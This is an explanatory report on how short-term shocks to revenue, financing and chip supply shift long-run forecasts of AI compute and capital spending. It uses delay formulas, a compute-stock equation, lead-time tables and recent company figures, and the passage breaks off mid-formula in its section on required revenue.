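# How short-term shocks affect long-run AI compute, investment and safety spending

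## What is being projected and what counts as a shock

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips in large data centres, and systems trained with more computing power, or compute, have generally performed better. Many AI forecasts therefore start from compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in the money companies spend on it. Compute has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Extending that growth to 2030 or 2035 gives a baseline, the path compute would follow if no shock occurred. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these trends, recommended starting from a baseline in which training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, then adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

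AI compute can keep growing only while someone pays for it and manufacturers can deliver the chips. Revenue can fall short for a year, lenders can withdraw, or a factory can fall behind. Such a shock can delay the growth in a ten-year forecast by anywhere from almost nothing to several years, depending mostly on whether investment returns to its old path. Spending on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, is exposed to the same shocks when it comes from the same budgets. One way to track it is the safety-funding ratio, which is safety spending divided by spending on AI capabilities.

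### The quantities that forecasts extend

The best-documented quantity is annual capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. It puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. These figures imply a 2024 total of about $250 billion and growth of about 70% a year from 2024 to 2026.

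The market-research firm TrendForce expects a wider group of nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That implies about $465 billion in 2025. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion. The rating agency Moody's forecasts more than $1 trillion from six companies, the five large American ones and the chip-rental firm CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The half-trillion-dollar gap is a poor measure of disagreement because the forecasts cover different groups and both figures are lower bounds. The companies have given investors little detail. Google expects its capex to rise "significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more".

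Capex pays for the compute stock, the AI chips installed and working at a given time. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides each chip's peak number of operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were installed and working, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date, so forecasters watch their capex closely.

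OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the clearest data of any individual laboratory because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These correspond to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The stock therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. The growth rate is approximate because the 2025 estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

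Training compute, the number of operations used to train one model, has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It acknowledges that data on leading companies' unpublished models are scarce after early 2025, so larger runs may exist and the trend is least certain for the most recent period.

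Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Researchers can't count it directly, so they infer it from how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grew fivefold in a year and better algorithms doubled what each operation achieved (the doubling is illustrative), effective compute would grow tenfold. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade ending in 2024 to larger scale, which leaves about a third for algorithms and everything else.

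### Why the quantities move apart

The amount of compute that a dollar of capex buys changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by an average of about 49% a year since 2023. Together with capex growth of 70% a year, that implies that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5 times a year, which matches the actual growth since 2024. But the improvement in performance per dollar was uneven. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Applying the average to a single year would therefore have produced a wrong forecast in both periods.

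Counting chips instead of dollars has a similar problem, because computing power per chip also changes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip production growing 1.65-fold and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. The split can be quite different over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

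Capex can also grow faster than compute. Google told investors that about 35% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went into data centres, which it expects to use for seven to forty years, and the rest into servers and networking equipment, which last about six. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent that quarter. Across the industry, leases and power contracts for future sites add no computing power now, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Higher prices also absorb some of the spending. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

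A yearly flow, such as capex, also differs from an accumulated total, such as the stock of chips. If a company with 100 chips buys another 100 every year and retires none, its spending is flat, but its stock doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. Flat capex can keep raising the stock for years, though at a falling rate, and the lead time between ordering chips and using them delays the effect further.

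Within a single laboratory, training compute follows the total stock of compute even less closely. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for customers) in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A laboratory whose stock is growing more slowly than before can move chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI estimated that leading laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for one to two years this way. A laboratory's stock can also grow faster than the world total as long as other users hold compute that it can take over. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their holdings each year, while the world total triples, reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

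A slowdown of that kind is foreseeable, so it belongs in the baseline. Epoch AI calculated that a straight extrapolation of OpenAI's compute leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that lengthening lead times would move the date to about 2035. A forecaster who kept 2030 as the baseline might later attribute the five-year delay to shocks that never happened.

### Returns, funding and supply

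A shock is an unexpected change in returns, funding or supply that moves investment off its baseline. Returns disappoint when revenue or profit comes in below plan, and this can happen while revenue grows quickly. The Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Suppose the company had committed itself to chips on the assumption of another tripling, to $120 billion. Revenue of $80 billion would then be a doubling, splendid by the standards of almost any other business, and a third short of the plan. (The plan is illustrative.)

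Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a milder disappointment in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 25% to $127.5 billion against an average forecast of $128.2 billion, and adjusted profit per share was $2.12 where analysts had expected $3.02, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. The shares lost more than 12% in the next session, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, so disappointing returns had made funding more expensive within a day. Alphabet nevertheless kept its 2026 capex plan at $195–205 billion and repeated that 2027 capex would be significantly higher, so the shock has not changed its investment so far.

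Funding shocks change the cost or availability of money through share prices, credit or interest rates, and they can hit a company even when its revenue is on plan. The largest spenders have become more exposed to these shocks. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, so their combined capex-to-cash-flow ratio (capex divided by operating cash flow) was above 1. Meta has started selling shares under a plan to raise nearly $100 billion, so a fall in its share price now directly affects what it can buy.

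How tight funding has already become is disputed. Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. His company SpaceX competes with such firms to rent out data-centre capacity, which is a reason to discount the remark somewhat. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as its test case and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Both claims could be true, since a small chip-rental firm and a laboratory with fast-growing revenue are very different borrowers.

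In a supply shock, buyers still have the money but lose access to chips, memory, electrical power, or the legal right to import any of these. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Moody's reports that buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, and that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten in parts of Europe. US export rules forbid direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though those companies can still use the chips remotely. Known limits like these belong in the baseline, and only an abrupt tightening of them would count as a shock.

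Supply problems can also raise capex without adding compute, so capex alone can be misleading. When Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026, it cited "expectations for higher component pricing", according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The part of the increase that covered higher prices added no compute. A sharp rise in memory prices could push capex above its baseline while pushing the compute stock below its baseline.

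Whether an event is unexpected depends on whose expectations are used. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a capex cut within six months, PYMNTS reported. Such a cut would hardly surprise those managers, but it would still be a shock relative to a forecast that assumes 70% annual growth will continue.

### Three recovery shapes and the delay they cause

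A shock's effect on a forecast for 2036 depends mostly on what happens in the years after it. In a catch-up recovery, the series grows faster than the baseline until it returns to its old path. For example, if baseline growth is 2.2-fold a year, a series that has dropped to half its path must grow about 3.1-fold a year to close the gap in two years. Suppliers would need to have that much to sell. Once the series is back on its path, it reaches later targets on time.

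In a level loss, the series returns to its old growth rate but stays a constant percentage below its old path. In a growth loss, it grows more slowly than before, so the gap keeps widening.

A level loss amounts to a fixed delay, which takes a few lines to derive. Let the baseline be C × G^t, where C is the starting value, G the factor by which the series grows each year and t the time in years. After the loss of a fraction s, the series follows (1 − s) × C × G^t. The delay d is the extra time it needs to reach the value that the baseline had at time t:

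(1 − s) × C × G^(t + d) = C × G^t

C and G^t cancel, which leaves G^d = 1/(1 − s). Taking logarithms gives

d = −ln(1 − s) / ln(G)

The delay does not depend on the time t, so targets for 2028 and 2036 slip by the same amount, as long as G does not change.

A 50% loss sets a series back by one doubling, so the delay is longer when growth is slower. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, the delay is 0.693/0.788, or about 0.9 years. If growth were 1.3-fold a year, the same loss would cause a delay of 0.693/0.262, or about 2.6 years. Growth would fall to roughly that rate in the long run if spending went flat and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective a year, their historical pace according to Epoch AI.

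The 2.2-fold figure is somewhat out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in H100-equivalents, has been growing fourfold a year. The table shows the formula's results for all four growth rates.

| Annual growth | Delay from a 10% loss | Delay from a 25% loss | Delay from a 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
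| 4-fold | 0.08 years | 0.21 years | 0.50 years |
| 3-fold | 0.10 years | 0.26 years | 0.63 years |
| 2.2-fold | 0.13 years | 0.36 years | 0.88 years |
| 1.3-fold | 0.40 years | 1.10 years | 2.64 years |

In long forecasts, the delay from an old shock can grow without any new shock. If baseline growth later slows from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year, a 50% gap that once equalled a delay of 0.9 years comes to equal 2.6 years. The formula also requires s and G to describe the same series. A 50% cut to one year's capex reduces the compute stock by a much smaller percentage, and a delay in compute need not equal the delay in what AI systems can do.

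With a growth loss there is no single delay to report. Suppose growth falls from G to a lower factor g and stays there. A target that the baseline would have reached after T years now arrives late by

d = T × (ln(G)/ln(g) − 1)

which rises in proportion to T. For an illustrative fall from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold growth, each year of the baseline adds about a third of a year of delay: one year for a target three years out, 3.4 years for a target ten years out. The damage looks minor at first and exceeds that of the 50% level loss for any target more than about 2.6 years away on the baseline.

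A one-off loss and a lasting fall in growth look the same in early data. If annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold, the series is 18% below its baseline after one year, just as it would be after a one-off loss of 18%. The one-off loss delays every later target by three months, but if the slower growth persists, the ten-year target is reached more than three years late.

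## How a cut in spending reaches the stock of computing power

A company that cuts its orders for chips still has the chips it bought before, so the cut affects the stock of computing power gradually. The size and length of the shortfall depend on how many old chips owners retire each year, how long new capacity takes to build, and what buyers do once the shock has passed.

### The stock equation

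Next year's stock is this year's stock, less retirements, plus purchases:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ) × K(t) + I(t)

Here K is the stock in units of computing power, δ is the share of it that owners retire during the year, and I is the computing power they buy and put to work.

An illustrative industry starts the year with 100 units of computing power. On its baseline, the stock grows 1.7-fold a year, and owners retire 20% of it each year. To reach 170 units, buyers must purchase 90, of which 20 replace retired units and 70 add to the stock. If a shock makes them halve their purchases to 45, the stock reaches 80 + 45 = 125 units. That is 26% below the baseline but still 25% more than at the start of the year.

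In the following year, baseline purchases are 153 units. If buyers return to that figure, the gap shrinks to 12%, because owners would have retired a fifth of the missing chips by then anyway and the rest are a smaller share of a larger stock. If purchases instead resume their 1.7-fold growth from the halved level, buyers buy only 76.5 units and the gap widens to 39%.

| Stock at the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
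|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 170 | 289 | 491 | 835 |
| Purchases return to their old path | 125 (−26%) | 253 (−12%) | 462 (−6%) | 812 (−3%) |
| Purchases grow from the halved level | 125 (−26%) | 177 (−39%) | 271 (−45%) | 438 (−48%) |

If purchases return to their old path, the gap shrinks each year by the factor (1 − δ)/G, where G is the baseline growth factor, which here gives 0.8/1.7, or 0.47. If they don't, the gap approaches 50%, the size of the original cut, and persists as a level loss. By the delay formula, a 26% gap equals about seven months of growth and a 50% gap about sixteen.

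To return to the old path, suppliers would have to raise deliveries from 45 units to 153 in a single year, a factor of 3.4. Closing the whole gap in that year would take 189 units, 4.2 times what they had just delivered.

The equation also shows why a pause threatens chipmakers more than users of compute. If buyers only kept the stock at 100, they would purchase 20 units instead of 90, so orders would fall by 78% while the stock stayed the same.

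Growth of 1.7-fold is slower than the industry's recent pace. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, with the same retirements, halving purchases for one year leaves the stock 35% smaller than it would have been. If purchases then recover, the gap shrinks to 11% after one year and 3% after two. A fast-growing stock consists mostly of recent purchases, so a one-year cut causes a larger gap at first, but the gap closes sooner.

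### Better chips for the same money

Performance per dollar determines how much computing power, the quantity in the equation, a company's budget can buy. If it improves by 30% a year, the long-run pace, spending has to rise by only 31% a year for purchases of compute to grow 1.7-fold a year. If it improves by 49% a year, the average since 2023, spending has to rise by 14%.

The same improvement makes postponing a purchase affect the stock differently from cancelling it. If the buyers in the example spend the money for the missing 45 units a year later, on top of their normal budget, it buys 58.5 units because chips are by then 30% more cost-effective. Closing the gap takes 36, so the stock ends the second year above its baseline. The buyers lose only a year's use of the missing chips, provided that the money is still there and that someone can supply so many chips at once.

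If the cut is permanent, better chips offset only part of the loss. With spending held at the halved dollar amount and chips improving by the same 30% a year, the stock is 45% below its baseline after two years and 59% below after three. This is a growth loss, because the stock's growth falls towards 1.3-fold a year.

More chips and better chips have contributed about equally to the growth in performance of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that the researchers attributed this to annual growth of 1.6 times in the number of chips and 1.6 times in performance per chip. A builder who could afford only as many chips as a year earlier would still get a machine 1.6 times as powerful, though newer chips usually cost more apiece.

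A single weak quarter is hard to interpret because buyers may have run out of money or may just be waiting a few months for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin chips and had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026.

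### How long chips stay in use

Chips leave the stock when they fail or when their owners switch them off to free space and electricity for newer ones. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of data centres in space, adds the permanent failure rate to the yearly improvement in the best available performance per watt. With illustrative rates of 5% for failures and 30% for improvement, a machine's output relative to the best available falls to about a quarter after four years. It can still perform 82% of the operations it started with, so obsolescence lowers the compute stock only if the owner switches the machine off.

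Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the figure at one to three years. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed about six years for their chips and servers, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). Analysts at SiliconANGLE defend six years as the emerging standard, arguing that owners can shift older chips to running trained models and to internal work.

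Part of the dispute over chip lifespans is about accounting. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of overstating profits by using depreciation schedules that spread the cost of chips over too many years. A shorter schedule would lower their reported profits, but the chips would keep running.

Records of actual use show that chips can remain useful after developers stop training frontier models on them. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It found that developers trained such models on each of the five retired chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards for a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. These periods start when the design goes on sale, so a company that buys a chip two years later gets about two years of frontier training out of it, after which the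 chip can do other work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, run chips hard for five to six years and then use them more lightly for several more. This is probably near the upper end of chip lifetimes, because a research centre has less reason than a cloud company to replace working equipment.

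A chip can lose nearly all its resale value and still work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a V100 sold on eBay for $60, a loss of 99.4%, and its successor, the A100, for $1,900, a loss of 84%. The paper puts the usual replacement cycle in data centres at about three years, but its researchers also ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on $60 cards.

The dispute over how long chips last matters less for the stock equation than it seems to. In a stock that grows 1.7-fold a year, most chips are young and few are due for replacement, so a retirement rate of 20% does not mean that chips last five years. If every chip lasts exactly six years, owners retire only about 3% of the stock in a given year. With a three-year life they retire 18%, and with a two-year life 37%. One year of halved purchases leaves the stock 21% below its baseline if chips last six years, 26%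 if they last three and 31% if they last two. Tripling the assumed lifetime therefore changes the first-year gap by ten percentage points, whereas the gap ends up near zero or near 50% depending on how purchases recover.

Owners can also delay retiring old chips when money is short. If the owners in the example had retired none during the bad year, the stock would have reached 145 units and the gap would have been 15% instead of 26%. They would have used more electricity and perhaps had more breakdowns. Delay helps least at sites with a fixed power supply, where an old chip takes up power that a newer one could turn into more computation. This matters less in a year when few new chips arrive to use that power.

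### Lead times and investment in steps

The analysis so far assumes that purchases come into use in the year they are ordered. In practice, lead times can run to several years. Even after a data centre has its roof, it still needs fitting out, racks and network connections, and Epoch AI assumes by default that this takes 150 days.

In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times lengthen as a laboratory's compute grows, because each larger scale requires a slower kind of construction. A laboratory can rent a few hundred or a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes months. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 A100s. Still larger quantities require new construction.

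| What has to happen | Laboratory's compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

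Lead time rises by roughly one year for each tenfold increase in compute, so cuts made in a single year can reduce the stock of computing power at different times. If a company cancels a chip order in 2027, it has fewer chips within months. If it cancels a large data centre that year, the shortfall appears in 2029 or 2030. Cancelling a chip factory at the same time would reduce chip supply in 2031 or 2032, possibly after demand has fully recovered.

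Edelman and Ho think investors won't commit the whole sum for a large expansion at the start, because the returns are too uncertain and the sums too large. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed almost $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait until the new models are earning money, and then decide on the next one. A mistake would then cost a hundredth as much as in a single thousandfold expansion. But each decision has to wait for the previous project to finish, and the projects take longer and longer, so lead times matter more than they would if investors committed all the money at the start.

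This reasoning lies behind the shift of OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The calculation starts from compute worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so a 2.2-fold step, which is about a third of a tenfold increase, adds about four months to every later step. If investors wait out the full lead time at each step, successive steps take roughly 1 year, 1.3 years, 1.7 years, 2 years and so on. Reaching a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time itself grows by less than two years, but the delays at each step add up. A rough reconstruction along these lines gives a total delay of four to six years, depending on whether the first step is already slower.

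The length of the delay therefore depends on how often investors pause to evaluate. If they scaled up tenfold at each step, the same rule would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by only one to three years. If they never paused, the delay would be less than two years.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons their estimate could be too high. Better benchmarks might let investors judge the returns before a model is deployed. Developers can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. They also consider it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to lead times. (They compare this with eight months in that passage, although their main estimate is a year.) At four months, the reconstruction above gives a delay of one to two years and a date of about 2032.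 The estimate could also be too low, because they left out the time it takes to train enough workers. They remain confident about the direction of the effect.

### The forecast and the build-out of 2026

The construction boom of 2026 is an early test of the lead-time argument. Two months after that argument was published, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used satellite images and permits to forecast that five American sites would pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by November 2026 the computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts at Amazon's New Carlisle site (used by Anthropic), 946 at Colossus 2, and 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. Cooling and other overheads bring total power to about 1.3 times these figures, so all three sites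 had passed one gigawatt.

Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Atlanta site were apparently late. An undated list from Epoch AI puts Prometheus at 676 megawatts of computing equipment, or roughly 880 megawatts in total, and the Atlanta site lower. Abilene also seems to have been late, since in June 2026 Epoch AI did not expect it to reach a million H100-equivalents until November. The delays are a matter of months, at sites that had been under construction for a year or more when the forecast came out.

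Build times were at the fast end of what Edelman and Ho had assumed. Their table gives two to three years for a project costing about $30 billion, which is roughly the cost of a gigawatt site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the tracked sites take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, though some of these times are projections, and the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. The comparison makes the builders look somewhat faster than they are, because Edelman and Ho measure from when a company plans the project to when a model is in use, while satellite images show only the construction in between.

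The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared. OpenAI's spending on compute has lately grown about threefold a year, faster than even the straight extrapolation. Worldwide, the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold rate of 2023, but the drop came before the forecast period. One year is too short to test the forecast, because the slower path lags the faster one by at most four months in the first step. So far, though, there is some evidence against the idea that investors wait for returns at every step, since they committed to the sites of 2027 and 2028 before those of 2026 were finished.

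Computing capacity at the largest single site grows in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that the record has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, though errors in the underlying data could put the rate anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. After Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, although the trend line would be at about 5 million by then. Someone watching only the record might mistake more than a year of stagnation in 2026 and 2027 for a shock, but the pause follows from construction schedules known in advance.

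### Why a temporary shock may persist

The gap in the first example stays small and shrinks only if purchases jump 3.4-fold in the year after the cut. Whether they can depends on what happened to suppliers during the cut. A chipmaker that cancelled a factory and reverses its decision a year later has to start again, which takes four to five years, and the makers of its equipment need 12 to 18 months to deliver. Suppliers also have to rehire or replace builders and engineers who found other work. Any research on chips or algorithms that was skipped during the shock leaves later products worse than they would have been.

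Economists have found similar damage in whole economies. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery*, followed a large set of rich and poor countries after financial and political crises. Growth usually resumed, but output on average stayed well below its old path for at least a decade, which is a level loss. This comparison may overstate the loss, because a crisis often ends a boom. If the boom had raised output above what the economy could sustain, output would have fallen below the old path even without the crisis. The loss of AI compute would be overstated in the same way if companies had been buying more than their customers would ever pay for.

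*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and colleagues, 2019) models firms that develop and adopt new technology more slowly when demand is weak, which leaves productivity lower even after demand returns. It attributes a significant part of the weak productivity growth after the 2008–09 recession to this slowdown. Chip design and AI research also depend on continuous spending.

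The same percentage loss matters less for AI compute than for an economy, because compute grows much faster. For example, a permanent loss of 5% sets back an economy that grows 3% a year by about 1.7 years, but sets back a compute stock that grows 2.6-fold a year by less than three weeks. Lasting damage has to be many times larger in percentage terms, or reduce the growth rate itself, to change a ten-year forecast of compute.

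Economic models usually express persistence as a single number, ρ (rho), the share of a disturbance that is left after one period. After n periods ρ^n remains, so the half-life, the time until half the disturbance is gone, is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(ρ)

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) sets the persistence of disturbances to the productivity of AI capital at 0.85, which gives a half-life of about 4.3 periods. The half-life would be one period at 0.5 and about 13.5 at 0.95, and at 1 the disturbance would never fade. Yango assumes the 0.85 rather than measuring it from AI investment, so it illustrates how persistence affects the half-life but gives little evidence of what the value should be.

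The choice makes a large difference to the results of the stock equation. Suppose that purchases start 50% below their old path, as before, and that 85% of the shortfall in purchases remains after each year. The stock is 26% below its baseline after one year, 35% after two and 36% after three. The gap then begins to close, but it is still 14% after ten years. Anyone who needs the compute is therefore hit hardest in the third year, two years after the worst year for chip sellers.

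Yango's model contains the same stock equation, with 12% of AI capital wearing out each period, but also assumes that part of any investment is wasted when its growth differs from normal. The waste rises with the square of the difference. With the paper's parameter and normal growth of 1.7-fold, investment that grows 2.2-fold loses 37.5% of its value. For a 3.4-fold rebound, the formula gives a loss of more than four times the money spent, which is impossible, so a rebound that large is outside the model's range. A forecaster who includes losses of this kind is therefore ruling out a quick recovery by assumption.

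### What pulls purchases back

Signed contracts limit how far purchases can fall. In the illustrative industry, if buyers must take 80% of the coming year's chips and cancel the rest, purchases fall by 20% and the stock ends the year 11% below its baseline instead of 26%. Long lead times add to this protection because they make buyers commit early. For example, buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory due in 2027 and 2028. The protection lasts only while the contracts run and the buyer can pay, so in a longer slump contracts mainly postpone the cut.

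When a buyer of computing power fails, the chips it used usually remain available to others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their compute and rent most of it from cloud companies. A cloud company whose tenant stops paying has a strong incentive to find another. Capacity already changes hands without a crisis. For example, Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own models, now serves Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so there is plenty of other capacity to take over. One of the three could recover quickly from a shock by renting what others had given up, as later internet companies did with the cheap fibre left over from the telecoms bust.

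Such transfers do less for the world's stock of computing power. A chip that changes owners helps maintain that stock only if it would otherwise have been scrapped. Cheap used capacity can even slow the recovery, because it competes with new chips. *DumpsterCluster* presents lower demand for new hardware as a benefit of reusing old cards, but lower demand would also give a chipmaker less reason to restart a factory.

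The strength of demand after the shock matters more than any of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that if companies are responding to a permanent rise in demand for computation, the investment boom can't be a temporary spike, because a larger stock needs more replacements every year. In the stock equation example, however, replacement alone supports purchases of only 20 of the original 90 units. The paper also reports that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed its initial cost within a few quarters. If that held for most sites, a company that stopped buying would soon want to start again. Such fast payback is hard to reconcile with Princeton CITP's view that the industry's financial assumptions may overstate its long-run sustainability by a factor of two.

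Competition between AI companies can quickly offset a spending cut by one of them. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record for the largest AI data centre since August 2024, some for only a few months. While chips are scarce, an order that one company cancels goes to another, and a company that pauses loses its place in the queue and a year of growth. A shock to one company may therefore barely change worldwide purchases. Competition does not offset a shock that hits all of them at once, such as lenders losing confidence in AI as a whole.

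## How revenue and financing set the next round of investment

Companies order chips and data centres based on the revenue they expect, then adjust the next order when the new capacity earns more or less than planned. Amazon's recent decisions follow this pattern. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure (capex) was $128 billion in 2025, and that it planned $200 billion for 2026 and raised the plan to $220 billion in July. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take up new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Amazon (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was 39% higher than a year earlier. It projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and plans to raise capex again to meet that demand.

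Because companies buy capacity to serve growth, a small cut to a revenue forecast can cause a much larger cut in capex. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year, expects $140 billion next year and needs $2 of capex for every extra dollar of annual revenue. It needs $80 billion of capex, but if it lowers its forecast to $130 billion, it needs only $60 billion. Expected revenue has fallen by 7% and capex by 25%, although the company still expects revenue to grow 30%. Economists call this the accelerator. When demand exceeds capacity, the cut also lowers the following year's revenue, which can make the lower forecast look justified.

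Signed orders make revenue forecasts more reliable. Microsoft has $677 billion of future commercial revenue under contract, 73% more than a year ago, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Meta's revenue is harder to forecast because its return on AI comes mostly through better-performing advertisements. AI may also displace Alphabet's existing revenue. Alphabet's managers acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. When an AI answer replaces an ordinary search, only the revenue beyond what that search would have earned helps pay for the chips.

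### How much revenue an investment needs

An investment pays if its revenue, after running costs, returns the purchase price over the life of the assets and gives lenders and shareholders the return they require. Let K be the capex, n the useful life in years, r the annual cost of capital, and m the margin, meaning the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The revenue needed each year is

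R = (K / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

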